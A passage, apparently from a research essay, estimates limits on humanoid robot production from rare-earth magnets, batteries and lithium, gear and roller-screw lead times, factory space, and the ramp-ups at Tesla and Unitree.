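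Actual output will be lower, because companies will cancel or delay some projects and new factories take time to reach full production. Lynas still runs at about 70 percent of capacity after more than a decade of production. The 18,000 tonnes of production that the IEA reports as planned for 2035 counts only the rare earths, which make up about 30 percent of a magnet's weight, so it corresponds to 60,000 tonnes of magnets. A reasonable guess for magnet output is therefore 50,000 tonnes in 2030. For 2028, about 35,000 tonnes seems right, since 10X will only just be starting up.

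| | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Magnet output outside China | 35,000 t | 50,000 t |
| Humanoids, if robots got all of it | 11.7 million | 16.7 million |
| If robots got a quarter | 2.9 million | 4.2 million |
| If robots got a tenth | 1.2 million | 1.7 million |

In an embargo, a tenth is more realistic than a quarter, at least at first, because other manufacturers would also have lost the roughly 58,000 tonnes they normally import from China. Many factories have already promised their output. Customers have contracted for everything 10X can make, and Independence will supply General Motors and Apple. Robot makers could offer more than those customers pay, but breaking the contracts might require a government order.

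Robot makers would need 8,700 tonnes of magnets during 2028, on the way to 12 million robots a year. That is a quarter of non-Chinese output, and getting it would be hard but possible in a national emergency. By December, however, they would be using 3,000 tonnes a month, slightly more than all the magnet makers outside China could produce. Heavy rare earths would be a problem sooner. Even at 53 grams of dysprosium each, the 2.9 million robots built that year would need about 150 tonnes, nearly three times as much metal as Lynas made in its last financial year.

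### Using less dysprosium, and recycling

Grain-boundary diffusion is the easiest way to use less dysprosium, because it doesn't reduce the motor's torque, and it roughly halves the amount in a magnet. Magnet makers already use it widely, and it suits the thin magnets in robot joints because the dysprosium has to diffuse only a few millimetres.

Outside China, though, the process depends on heavily patented methods and a single equipment supplier. The IEA reports that the equipment costs more than ten times as much as in China and takes longer to arrive. Magnet makers elsewhere may therefore use more dysprosium per magnet than Chinese makers for some years, even though they have less of it.

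Recycled rare earths make magnets as strong as those made from newly mined material. MP Materials has agreed to supply Apple with magnets made from recycled material starting in 2027. The IEA estimates that recycling could reduce the need for newly mined rare earths by up to 35 percent by 2050. Most factory scrap is now in China, but old car motors and wind turbines will provide more scrap later, particularly in Europe.

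Old robots would supply little scrap during a rapid expansion. If production doubled every year and each robot lasted three years, the robots wearing out would contain an eighth of the magnets needed for new ones. In *Policy and concentrated supply set to drive rare earth magnet prices*, Oxford Economics also expects recycling to give limited protection against a sudden shock, because it needs investment, qualification and a reliable supply of scrap.

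Companies can still cut their use of rare earths substantially over several years. After China's 2010 export restrictions, Japan's government worked with industry to reduce the country's rare earth demand by 30 percent.

### A robot knee with ferrite magnets

Ferrite is cheap and contains no rare earths, but its energy product is only about 30 kJ/m³, compared with 400 for strong NdFeB. The field of a magnet rises with the square root of its energy product, so putting ferrite magnets of the same size into the same motor changes the torque by a factor of about

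$$\sqrt{\frac{30}{400}} \approx 0.27$$

The torque of the example motor falls from 2.3 Nm to 0.63 Nm. The designer has three ways to restore the knee's 75 Nm:

- Raise the gear ratio from 33 to about 120. The motor then has to spin 3.7 times as fast to move the knee at the same speed, and its inertia at the joint is 13 times as large. A knee like that reacts poorly when the foot hits the ground.
- Widen the rotor from 6 cm to 11.5 cm, which would make the knee bulky.
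- Lengthen the rotor from 2 cm to 7.3 cm. If the motor's steel and copper weigh 0.5 kg to begin with, this adds about 1.3 kg.

Lengthening all 12 large motors would add about 16 kg, or a fifth of the weight of a 75 kg robot. The extra weight would require even stronger motors. The longer coils would also give off about 3.7 times as much heat while the robot held a load.

Engineers can recover part of this loss by standing ferrite magnets on edge between pieces of steel, so that two magnets feed each pole of the rotor. If that doubled the field in the gap, the motor would produce 55 percent of the original torque and would need to be only 1.8 times as long to match the original. Designers would also have to protect the magnets in cold weather, because ferrite, unlike NdFeB, becomes easier to demagnetise as it cools.

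### Iron nitride and motors without magnets

Iron nitride could in theory match or beat NdFeB using only iron and nitrogen. The American company Niron Magnetics makes it on a pilot scale and is building a factory for 1,500 tonnes a year. Real samples have been much weaker than the theory allows. With iron nitride magnets that have an energy product of 80 kJ/m³, the example motor would produce about 45 percent of the torque it does with NdFeB. Iron nitride also loses its magnetism easily in an opposing field, so one of its hardest uses would be in a robot crouching with a heavy box.

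Other motors have no permanent magnets. In an induction motor, the changing field of the outer coils creates currents in the rotor. A wound-rotor motor has powered coils on the rotor. A reluctance motor uses a steel rotor shaped so that it turns to line up with the field. All three types are on sale, and Tesla and BMW have sold cars with magnet-free motors.

Magnet-free motors suit cars better than robot joints because they compare worse with magnet motors at small sizes. Shrinking a whole motor doesn't weaken the field of a permanent magnet, but it does weaken the field of an electromagnet, because the thinner coils carry less current. Magnet-free motors typically produce half to two-thirds as much torque as a magnet motor of the same size, and an even smaller share when the motors are very small. The small motors in Optimus's arms would therefore be among the hardest to replace.

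The table compares the options in the example knee. The figures for iron nitride and magnet-free motors are rough.

| Option | Torque from a motor of the same size | Motor length needed | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| NdFeB with less dysprosium | About 100% | 1× | On sale |
| Recycled NdFeB | About 100% | 1× | On sale in small amounts |
| Samarium-cobalt | About 75% | 1.3× | On sale, but China controls exports |
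| Magnet-free motor | 50–67% | 1.5–2× | On sale for cars and factories |
| Ferrite, with the field concentrated | About 55% | 1.8× | On sale, rarely for robot joints |
| Iron nitride | About 45% | 2.2× | Pilot production |
| Ferrite, simple swap | 27% | 3.7× | Magnets on sale |

Lynas's samarium could eventually make samarium-cobalt magnets available without a Chinese licence, though they also need cobalt and are more brittle than NdFeB.

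A country cut off from Chinese magnets would probably do best to use ferrite and magnet-free motors in appliances and cars, leaving its rare-earth magnets for robots. Each electric car that switched to a magnet-free motor would free enough magnets for about one humanoid. Supplying a million robots a year this way would require magnet-free motors in about a million cars a year, a change carmakers could make within a few years but are unlikely to make within one.

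## Are battery cells or lithium a limit?

Carmakers would compete with robot makers for battery cells as well as magnets, but a robot needs very few cells. At about 2 kWh per robot, building 12 million humanoids a year would use around 1 percent of the world's current cell production, and building a billion a year would use all of it.

### How long a humanoid runs on one charge

Most humanoids run for only two to four hours on a charge, while an industrial shift lasts eight to twelve, according to the cell maker LG Energy Solution's *Humanoid Robots Are Changing Everyday Life* (2026). Robot makers report similar runtimes. Figure's *F.03 Battery Development* gives five hours for the Figure 03, 1X's *NEO* product page gives four for its home robot, and Unitree gives about three for its H2 Plus. Boston Dynamics' *Atlas spec sheet* (2025) gives four hours in general use but only two with heavy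 lifting.

Two Tesla engineers said in an October interview that the Optimus battery pack holds about 2.5 kWh, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉Optimus上岗，为CyberCab无人车充电* (2026). In 2022, Tesla said the robot drew about 100 watts sitting and 500 watts walking briskly, according to Teslarati.

| Robot | Battery pack | Running time | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Optimus | 2.5 kWh | About 5 hours of brisk walking | 500 W |
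| Figure 03 | 2.3 kWh | 5 hours | 460 W |
| Unitree H2 Plus | 0.97 kWh | About 3 hours | 320 W |
| 1X NEO | 0.84 kWh | 4 hours | 210 W |
| Atlas | | 4 hours, or 2 with heavy lifting | |

The running time for Optimus is the pack size divided by Tesla's 2022 figure for walking power. The average power of the next three robots is the pack size divided by the running time.

Tesla originally described its 2.3 kWh pack as "perfect for about a full day of work", according to IEEE Spectrum. For the pack to last eight hours, the robot would have to draw less than 290 watts on average. Based on Tesla's power figures, that would require sitting for more than half the shift.

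A bigger pack would extend runtime, but the torso has little room and the legs have to carry the weight. Running Figure 03 for 12 hours would take 5.5 kWh. If a finished pack stores about 200 watt-hours per kilogram, the pack's weight would rise from about 12 kg to 28 kg, and the robot would need stronger actuators that use more power.

Designers have already made some of the easier improvements to battery packs. Figure's first robot carried its battery in an external backpack. Two generations later, the company has raised energy density by 94 percent and made the battery's steel and aluminium case part of the torso's structure. Solid-state cells, which replace the liquid inside a cell with a solid, could store more energy in the same space. But the market-research firm SNE Research, cited by LG Energy Solution, expects only 0.04 GWh of them in robots in 2030, enough for 20,000 robots with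 2 kWh each.

### Spare packs, charging breaks and cables

A robot that swaps its battery can keep working while the empty one charges. If robots share a pool of spares, the number of packs needed per robot is

$$1 + \frac{t_{\text{charge}}}{t_{\text{run}}}$$

where $t_{\text{charge}}$ is the time a pack takes to charge and $t_{\text{run}}$ is how long it lasts. An Atlas pack charges in 1.5 hours, so each robot needs about 1.4 packs in general use and 1.75 with heavy lifting. Atlas walks to a charging station and changes its own battery in three minutes.

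Walker S2, a humanoid made by the Chinese company UBTECH, changes its own battery within three minutes. It has two batteries and can run on one. Its software chooses between swapping and charging based on how urgent the work is. The robot can walk for two hours or stand for four, and a battery takes 90 minutes to recharge, according to Live Science's *China launches world's first robot that can run by itself 24/7*.

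Robots that stop to charge need no spare batteries but spend less time working. Figure 03 charges at 2 kW, so a full charge takes at least 70 minutes and the robot can work about 81 percent of the time. NEO needs six minutes of charging per hour of running, so it can work 91 percent of the time.

Swapping makes a bigger difference for Atlas. When lifting heavy loads, it would work 57 percent of the time if it stopped to charge and 98 percent if it swapped packs, so the same number of robots would do 1.7 times as much work. By McKinsey's figures, a second pack adds only 5 to 10 percent to the cost of a robot's parts. The pack also needs no gearboxes or magnets, so when those are scarce, robot makers should buy spare packs.

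A robot that stays at one machine could instead run from a mains cable, with a small battery for bursts of power and for moving between workstations. An ordinary wall socket can easily supply 460 watts. A cable is less practical for a robot that carries boxes across a warehouse.

### Cells and lithium at the three test rates

Denain and Rivière estimate world battery output at 2 billion kWh (2,000 GWh) a year and list batteries among the parts that don't limit robot production. At 2 kWh per robot, all of that output would supply a billion humanoids a year.

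The lithium needed per kWh follows from how much the battery industry uses. Jaskula (2026), in *Lithium*, a summary for the US Geological Survey, estimates that the world consumed 263,000 tonnes of lithium in 2025, 88 percent of it for batteries. Dividing by Denain and Rivière's figure gives

$$\frac{0.88 \times 263{,}000\text{ tonnes}}{2{,}000\text{ GWh}} \approx 0.12\text{ kg per kWh}$$

A 2 kWh pack therefore takes about 0.24 kg of lithium. The table compares the robots' needs with world cell output and with the 290,000 tonnes of lithium that mines produced in 2025. (The mine figure leaves out the United States, which has one commercial operation.)

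| Robots a year | Cells, one pack each | Cells, two packs each | Lithium, one pack each | Lithium, two packs each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2 GWh (0.1%) | 4 GWh (0.2%) | 240 t (0.1%) | 480 t (0.2%) |
| 12 million | 24 GWh (1.2%) | 48 GWh (2.4%) | 2,900 t (1%) | 5,800 t (2%) |
| 1 billion | 2,000 GWh (100%) | 4,000 GWh (200%) | 240,000 t (83%) | 480,000 t (166%) |

Twelve million robots would need about as much battery capacity as 400,000 electric cars with 60 kWh batteries. Lithium would be no harder to find than the cells. In 2025, mines produced 27,000 tonnes more lithium than the world consumed, over nine times what 12 million robots with one pack each would need. Mining Technology's growth forecasts for 2026 imply about 20,000 extra tonnes from China and Argentina alone.

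Replacement packs would add to demand later. A robot drawing 460 watts around the clock uses about 4,000 kWh a year. If its cells last 1,500 full charges, a 2 kWh pack delivers 3,000 kWh and wears out after nine months of use. Over a three-year life, the robot would use about four packs, regardless of how many spares it shared.

Once the fleet stopped growing, building 12 million such robots a year and keeping the existing ones running would take 96 GWh of cells a year, only about 5 percent of current output. At a billion robots a year, it would take 8,000 GWh, four times current output. Most of the demand for replacement packs would come after the first year, because nearly all the robots would be new until then. Recyclers could recover lithium from the worn-out packs.

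### Would a billion robots take ten times today's lithium?

In the discussion of his essay on robot production, Todd relayed a suggestion that making a billion robots a year would require ten times current lithium production. Ten times the 2025 output is 2.9 million tonnes, or 2.9 kg per robot. At 0.12 kg of lithium per kWh, that is enough to give each robot a 24 kWh battery.

A pack that size would hold about half as much energy as the 48 kWh battery in Tesla's Cybercab robotaxi (Motor1, *Tesla Cybercab Finally Reveals Key Specs*). It would weigh about 120 kg, while the entire Atlas robot weighs 90 kg. A robot that used four 2 kWh packs over its life would need only 8 kWh in total. The tenfold claim is therefore about 12 times too high for robots with one pack each, and three times too high with replacements included.

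The same multiple makes sense for a fleet of ten billion robots. Ryan Castilloux, whose warning about magnets in S&P Global assumed that many by 2040, said they would also take more than ten times current lithium production. That is about 0.29 kg per robot, enough for a 2.4 kWh pack. Like his magnet figure, the lithium figure is a total for the whole fleet, so building the robots over ten years would take roughly today's lithium output each year. The claim in the discussion of Todd's essay may have come from confusing a fleet of ten billion with production of one billion a year.

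Castilloux also warned that ten billion robots could use four times current annual copper production, or roughly 9 kg per robot at a world mine output of about 23 million tonnes a year. An S&P Global study gives 16.5 million tonnes for the same number of robots, or less than 2 kg each. Even at 9 kg each, 12 million robots a year would use only about 0.5 percent of world mine output.

Other warnings are less specific about the number of robots. Chris Berry, head of the advisory firm House Mountain Partners, said that current output of rare earths, copper, nickel and lithium could not meet expected demand from robots, especially as other industries compete for the metals. S&P Global reports his warning alongside Citi's forecast of 1.3 billion AI robots by 2035 and 4 billion by 2050, and Morgan Stanley's forecast of more than 1 billion by mid-century. A billion robots with one 2 kWh pack each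 would contain about 240,000 tonnes of lithium, which is less than mines produced in 2025, and Morgan Stanley's forecast spreads that demand over about 25 years.

S&P Global also reports that lithium and nickel have become abundant, while copper is likely to run short because of demand from many other industries. It calculates that mines that opened between 2020 and 2024 had an average lead time of 17.9 years. That would be a serious problem if a sudden rise in demand required new mines, but lithium output grew 31 percent in 2025 as companies finished projects they had started years earlier. The extra lithium produced that year would be enough for about 280 million robots.

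SNE Research has a much smaller forecast of 53 million humanoids cumulatively by 2040, with 138 GWh of batteries in total, or 2.6 kWh per robot. That total would equal about 7 percent of one year's cell output.

### What could still delay batteries

Not every cell suits a robot. Hawkins (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Batteries*, explains that a torso pack has to store as much energy as possible and also supply short bursts of power to many joints at once. These aims conflict because the thick electrodes that store the most energy also resist sudden current. When the joints draw a burst of power, the pack's voltage drops, and the robot's controllers can cut out mid-step.

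Engineers describe a cell's power by its discharge rate. At 1C, a cell empties in an hour, and at 8C in seven and a half minutes. LG Energy Solution offers a small cylindrical cell for humanoids that can discharge at up to 8C. A 2.3 kWh pack of these cells could provide more than 18 kW, far more than most robots are likely to need. If recovering from a stumble briefly took 4 kW, Figure 03 would need less than 2C, while the H2 Plus, with its smaller pack, would need about 4C. Cordless power tools already use cells that can discharge at these rates.

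Much of the world's cell output is large flat cells for cars and grid storage, which are harder to fit into a robot's torso. But even if only a tenth of world output were suitable for robots, 12 million robots would use 12 percent of that tenth with one pack each and 24 percent with two. LG Energy Solution already supplies cylindrical cells to six robotics companies. It argues that the cells' standard sizes and mature production process let it supply them faster, although it has an interest in selling them.

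Safety testing may delay new models more than cell supply does. No standard existed for humanoid batteries, so Figure had to develop one with a testing laboratory. The standard has 23 main tests, covering hazards such as impact, heat and electrical interference. Figure also spent a year developing ways to stop a fire in one cell from spreading or sending flames out of the pack. However, once a company has certified a design, it can make millions of identical packs.

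The rules for using the robots are less settled. The engineering consultancy Exponent (2026) notes that some safety standards treat batteries above 1 kWh as large and usually confine them to commercial and industrial sites. The batteries in NEO and the H2 Plus are just under that limit, while those in Optimus and Figure 03 exceed it. Regulators also haven't decided what a home needs to charge such a robot safely, or how a business should handle the fire risk of charging hundreds together. Warehouses might therefore have to wait for a fire inspection before using their robots, even if batteries were plentiful.

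China's position in batteries is a more serious risk for robot makers elsewhere. Its mines produced only about 21 percent of the world's lithium in 2025, less than Australia's, by Jaskula's figures. But China made 63 percent of the world's lithium compounds, the form that battery makers buy, according to IISD's *Commodity Profile Lithium* (2026). It also makes most of the world's cells and an even larger share of the cathode material and graphite used in them. Its suspended export controls cover some of these products.

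A Chinese embargo would hurt carmakers far more than robot makers. Even if countries outside China made only a fifth of the world's cells, that 400 GWh would be enough for 200 million robots. Factories there depend on Chinese cathode material and graphite, so output could fall sharply once stocks ran out. But the 2.9 million robots built on the way to 12 million a year would need only 5.8 GWh, the same as 97,000 electric cars, and robot makers could afford to outbid car buyers.

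## How long does it take to expand the whole supply chain?

A company that ordered entirely new capacity in China, from gear factories to final assembly, would probably get its first robot after about 19 months, or 25 months if the design used roller screws. The assembly plant would take only eight of those months. A robot maker needs every component to build a robot, so a year's delay in gears holds up production even if battery cells are plentiful.

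### How lead times combine

A lead time is the time from the decision to add capacity to the first usable output. Stages that run in parallel take as long as the slowest one, while the times of consecutive stages add up. For example, a gear maker may need a building that takes 12 months to put up and machines that take 18 months to arrive. It can start installing the machines after 18 months if it orders them when construction begins, but only after 30 months if it orders them once the building is finished.

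The time to the first robot is therefore

$$T = \max(T_{\text{plant}},\ T_{\text{motors}},\ T_{\text{gears}},\ T_{\text{screws}}) + T_{\text{assembly}}$$

where each term in the brackets is the sum of the steps for that part.

Once production starts, the part with the lowest component ceiling sets the rate. According to Denain and Rivière's figures, planetary gearboxes and cycloidal reducers share the lowest ceiling, at 500,000 humanoids a year. Doubling the output of planetary gearboxes alone would not increase production of robots of that design. Doubling both would allow a million a year, and strain wave gears would then be the limit.

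Making 3 million humanoid robots a year would require more output of eight parts: the three reducers, torque sensors, encoders, and roller, ball and lead screws. Making 12 million would also require more motion controllers and servo motors. If production of each of these ten parts had a 90 percent chance of expanding on schedule, independently of the others, the chance that all ten did would be 35 percent.

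Elon Musk told investors in October 2026 that Optimus has about 10,000 parts and that the weakest link in the supply chain determines how many robots Tesla can build (易, 2026, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*). Most of those parts are probably ordinary, but a shortage of an ordinary part, such as a connector, can also stop a production line.

### From order to finished robot

Suppose a Chinese company decides on January 1, 2028 to make 100,000 more full-size humanoids a year, and places firm orders with all its suppliers that day. None of its gear or screw suppliers has spare capacity.

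| Part of the chain | Steps, in months | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly plant | Build and equip (8) | 8 |
| Motors | Add tooling and winding machines to existing plants (6), qualification (3) | 9 |
| Reducers | Build factory (12), install machines (1), trial batches (2), qualification (3) | 18 |
| Roller screws | Wait for thread grinders while the building goes up (18), install them (1), trial batches (2), qualification (3) | 24 |

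The plant figure is the time Tesla took in Shanghai. For reducers, the times for the first two steps come from Laifual's plans, and the wait for grinders is the middle of Leaderdrive's range. The other times are guesses, and the three months for qualification is short, given that General Motors took about a year to qualify MP Materials' magnets.

Building and testing the robot might take another month, so the first one would be ready after 25 months, in early February 2030. The assembly plant would stand idle for 16 months before the screws arrived. If every joint used a rotary actuator, the company could have its first robot after 19 months, in August 2029.

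Building the plant twice as fast would save no time in either case. Getting the grinders after 12 months instead of 18 would save six months, because the screws would then be ready at the same time as the reducers. A much bigger order could delay the first robot with roller screws until early 2031, if the grinder maker had to spend a year expanding its workshop before starting.

These times apply only to new capacity. Gear makers had idle lines in 2025, and a robot maker could get part of its order from those lines while the new factories were being built.

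### How long an assembly plant takes

Denain and Rivière estimate that a new robot factory in China would take 6 to 9 months if money were no object, compared with the usual 10 to 12. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production of cars in eight months. In most Western countries, a comparable project takes two years or more.

A Western company can save time by refitting a car plant, which takes 6 to 10 months in the United States. Ford, for example, converted a 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months. Refitting saves little time in China, where companies can construct a new building just as fast.

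To work out how many factories the world would need, Denain and Rivière started from RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot humanoid factory owned by the American company Agility. It makes only 150 to 500 robots a year but has a target of 10,000. They assumed that it could reach 60 percent of the target, which gives about 0.09 robots per square foot a year. Car factories make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot. At RoboFab's density, 10 million humanoids a year would need

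$$\frac{10\text{ million}}{0.09} \approx 110\text{ million square feet}$$

They equate this to about 20 factories on the scale of Tesla's in Texas. That works out to 5.5 million square feet each, compared with 4.5 million for Tesla's Shanghai factory. By the same method, 12 million robots a year would need about 24 such factories, and a billion a year would need about 2,000, with a total floor area of roughly 1,000 square kilometres.

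The estimate could be wrong in either direction. It assumes that RoboFab will make 12 to 40 times as many robots as it does now in the same space. But a humanoid weighs about a twentieth as much as a car, so a mature robot factory should be able to produce more per square foot than a car factory. Tesla would need to do this in Texas, where Musk told investors in July that it aspired to build 10 million robots a year, according to AllMind's transcript. That would put the output of all 20 factories on one site.

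Labour looks manageable. Denain and Rivière estimate that building the 20 factories would take 40,000 construction workers and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000 people, most of whom could train during construction. At RoboFab's planned staffing level of 500 people in 70,000 square feet, the factories would need nearly 800,000 workers, but Denain and Rivière expect larger factories to need fewer workers per square foot. Even that many would be feasible worldwide, though hard to recruit in one region within a year.

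### Why suppliers wait for guaranteed orders

The example assumes that every supplier starts on the first day. If the gear maker waited until the assembly plant opened, its 18 months would come after the plant's eight, and the first robot with rotary joints would take 27 months instead of 19.

Suppliers have good reasons to delay expanding. A production line that costs $10 million and earns $2.5 million a year takes four years to pay for itself. If the customer redesigns its robot's joints after two years and no other buyer wants the old part, the supplier has recovered only half its money. Robot designs do change that quickly, and this was one reason Leaderdrive postponed its expansion.

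McKinsey argues that robot makers can't offer the long-term volume guarantees that would persuade suppliers to invest, because they don't know when their robots will be good enough to sell in large numbers. It expects large-scale investment once buyers can predict their orders several years ahead, designs stabilize and companies agree on common interfaces between parts. None of these conditions fully holds yet. For now, most robot makers design their own actuators, so each pays separately for engineering that a shared supplier could do once.

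Tesla has taken the same route and makes many Optimus parts itself. When an analyst asked Musk whether suppliers were investing alongside Tesla, he named Samsung and TSMC for chips and Panasonic for battery cells, according to AllMind. These companies could sell most of their output to other customers if Optimus failed. His colleague Karn Budhiraj added memory chips, moulded metal parts and flexible circuits. Neither named a maker of precision gears or roller screws, which would have fewer other customers.

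A large buyer could solve this problem by guaranteeing orders. At Laifual's average price of $86, the 12 strain wave gears in each of a million robots would cost about $1 billion a year. Tesla expected to spend around $20 billion on all its factories and equipment in 2026, according to 易, so it could afford to guarantee several years of gear orders. If robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, buyers would probably offer these guarantees within weeks. Suppliers could then all start expanding at the same time, but they would still have to build their factories and wait for machines.

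### How fast production grew in past emergencies

Denain and Rivière also compared how fast output of other complicated products grew before and after shocks that suddenly raised demand. They express growth as an annual multiplier, so 2 means that output doubled in a year. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures. The final column shows annual humanoid production after three years if it started at 200,000 a year and grew at the post-shock rate.

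| Product | Before the shock | After | Acceleration | Humanoids a year after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× | 2.2 | 4.4 million |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 1.7 | 18 million |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 1.4 | 1.4 million |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1× | 4.65× | 4.7 | 20 million |
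| Small piloted drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11× | 1.32× | 1.2 | 0.5 million |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1× | 1.7× | 1.7 | 1 million |

In the cases Denain and Rivière consider most comparable, growth multipliers rose 1.4- to 2.2-fold. They assume humanoid production will be doubling every nine months by the end of 2027, which is a multiplier of about 2.5 a year. Applying the same increase to humanoids gives a multiplier of 3.5 to 5.5 a year. Three years at those rates would take output from 200,000 to between 9 and 34 million, which they round to 10 to 30 million.

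Those numbers depend heavily on the nine-month doubling time. Applying an acceleration to that growth rate assumes that an industry already growing very fast can speed up by the same proportion as one growing slowly. The last column of the table avoids that assumption, and half of its results are 1.4 million or less. American tanks are the best precedent for the higher numbers, because their output was already growing 2.57-fold a year and its growth still sped up to 4.47-fold a year.

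Robot production could expand faster than these precedents suggest, because robots that could replace much of the world's manual labour would attract far more money than any of these products did. It could also expand more slowly, because wartime governments could order whole industries to switch. Car makers turned their factories over to military vehicles, and output fell sharply as soon as the demand ended. A gear maker with a new factory would fear the same. Even with government money and wartime urgency, building a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing took four years. A simpler product can expand without large factories. Ukraine's production of small drones began in small workshops and grew to over 2 million a year, although the growth looks modest in the worldwide figures.

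### The forecast for 2030

Denain and Rivière used these precedents and their estimates of factory construction and reducer supply to forecast what would follow a jump in demand at the end of 2027. Companies would spend much of 2028 building capacity, leaving only about two years for full-speed growth.

| Humanoids a year by the end of 2030 | Their assessment | Increase from 200,000 | Doubling time over three years | Doubling time if 2028 is flat |
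|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5–3 million | Clearly achievable | 7.5- to 15-fold | 9–12 months | 6–8 months |
| 5–10 million | Plausible | 25- to 50-fold | 6–8 months | 4–5 months |
| Above 15 million | Needs things to go unusually well | Over 75-fold | Under 6 months | Under 4 months |

The lowest range is cautious, because output would reach 3.2 million by the end of 2030 if it kept doubling every nine months, even without a jump in demand. The middle range requires reducer makers to expand aggressively and several waves of factories to finish on schedule. Going above 15 million would probably also require robots with simple hands.

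The most important assumption is that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion. Denain and Rivière don't model a superintelligent AI directing it. They also mostly leave out robots building other robots, which they expect to matter greatly, but only after companies have deployed large numbers of capable machines. The forecast is therefore a baseline for judging how much difference AI would have to make.

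They also assume that demand is enormous and funding is not a constraint. Their totals are global, so one country could do much worse if it lost access to Chinese magnets or Japanese gears.

The 5 to 10 million range looks reasonable as an optimistic case, but 3 to 5 million seems more likely without help from advanced AI. Going by the example above, the first gears from new factories would arrive in mid-2029, about 18 months after the shock. Suppliers would then have only 18 months to increase output 25-fold or more, apart from what they could add by filling idle lines and putting more machines in existing buildings.

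### Which part would run short first?

Denain and Rivière identify reducers as the first bottleneck. McKinsey puts both strain wave gears and planetary roller screws in its high-risk group, but considers the risk for the screws "even more acute".

Denain and Rivière base their component ceilings on present output, while McKinsey looks at how hard it would be to buy more. The ceiling for roller screws is three times as high as the one for planetary gearboxes, but McKinsey rates roller screws as riskier because they have few suppliers, long lead times and few substitutes. Planetary gearboxes could therefore run short first even if roller screw production took longer to expand.

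Magnets have a similar split, since world output is ample but McKinsey also considers China's control over the supply. McKinsey's high-risk group also includes linear guides, which keep a sliding part on its track. McKinsey sees enough total capacity for linear guides, but a shortage of versions small and durable enough for a humanoid.

The two analyses disagree more directly about reducers. Denain and Rivière estimate that the strain wave gears now made each year could equip twice as many robots as the cycloidal reducers. McKinsey considers cycloidal reducers easier to scale up, because more industries use them and strain wave gears need tighter tolerances. If the world makes 2.7 million strain wave gears a year, as the makers' sales suggest, rather than 12 million, McKinsey is right that strain wave gears are scarcer.

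The next table shows current supply and the time needed to expand it. The expansion times for reducers and screws come from the example above, and the time for magnets is MP Materials' schedule for its 10X factory.

| Part | Humanoids a year from present output | Time to first output from a new factory | Can designers avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducers | 225,000–500,000 | About 18 months | Only by using screws or much bigger motors |
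| Roller screws | Up to 1.5 million | About 24 months | Yes, with rotary actuators |
| Magnets, worldwide | 100 million | Little need for one at 12 million robots a year | Only with heavier motors |
| Magnets outside China | 6–10 million | About 30 months | Only with heavier motors |

Reducers are more likely to be the first bottleneck worldwide, because robots designed without roller screws need even more reducers. McKinsey's ranking fits Optimus better, because its current design relies on roller screws.

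### What happened when companies tried to expand

The fastest growth so far has come from Chinese companies selling fairly simple robots. Unitree built over 6,500 humanoids in 2025 and shipped over 5,500 of them, according to 凤凰网. Irving Chen, a regional director at Unitree, said in July 2026 that the company's shipments would at least double that year and might almost triple.

Unitree appears to be on course to double its 2025 output in 2026. Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026) reports that the company had built about 18,000 humanoids in total by August 12. Subtracting the 6,500 from 2025 leaves at most 11,500 for the first seven and a half months of 2026. The actual number is a little lower because the total includes robots built before 2025, but doubling at a steady pace would have required only about 8,000 by then.

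Unitree plans to raise its capacity to up to 30,000 robots a year, partly through a new factory that would make about 20,000. It has less reason to expand further while customers remain scarce. Research and education account for more than 70 percent of its humanoid revenue and industry for only 9 percent, according to 凤凰网.

AgiBot, which shipped 5,200 humanoids in 2025, has also grown quickly. ChinaTechNews reports that AgiBot and Unitree together made about three-quarters of world shipments in the first half of 2026. Counterpoint put the world total for that period at 22,000, so the two companies shipped about 16,500 robots in six months, compared with fewer than 11,000 in all of 2025.

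Makers outside China, including Figure and Tesla, shipped very few robots in that half-year. TechNode puts the Chinese share of shipments at over 97 percent. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) cites the head of a Chinese industry body for the same share and for a Chinese total of more than 40,000. Even at that total, the highest count so far, companies elsewhere would have shipped only about 1,200 robots. Shipment counts may miss robots that a company builds for its own use, as Tesla does.

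Tesla's record shows how a more complicated design slows a ramp-up:

| What Tesla or its managers planned | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5,000 robots in 2025 | Probably missed |
| First production line running before the end of 2026 | Started by October 2026 |
| A line for a million robots a year by the end of 2026 | Most of it installed by October 2026, with full output at least a year away |
| More than 1,000 robots a week by the end of 2026 | Several hundred a week in August |

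The first two plans appear in techyes' *Tesla optimus gen 3 q1 2026 earnings*, which says Tesla is unlikely to have met the 2025 goal. The million-a-year line dates from October 2025, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). Lambert relays the weekly goal from a report by The Information, which puts output in the second quarter of 2026 at only a few dozen robots a week.

Tesla took about five and a half months to refit its building in Fremont, California, for Optimus production, slightly less than the 6 to 10 months that Denain and Rivière give. It stopped making Model S and Model X cars there in early May 2026. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) describes the company removing the car lines and installing the first lines for Optimus. On October 21, Tesla announced that production had begun and that the first robots had met its standard for mass production.

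Reaching full speed will take much longer. Musk expects to need at least another year to reach about 20,000 robots a week, according to *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026). Full output would then come at least 17 months after the last car. Refit times, like the eight months in Shanghai, measure only how soon a plant can make its first products. Tesla warns investors that production can fall short of installed capacity because machines break down and parts run short.

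The new timetable is still ambitious. Going from 500 robots a week in August 2026 to 20,000 in October 2027 would mean doubling output about every 2.6 months. At full speed, the line would have to finish a robot every 30 seconds.

Tesla attributes the delay partly to components and partly to the robot itself. One of its engineers said the hands and custom gears still need work, and Musk also cited the AI and the risk that robots wear out after a month of use. The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins* also describes trouble with automated equipment on the production lines. These reports do not list magnets or batteries among the causes.

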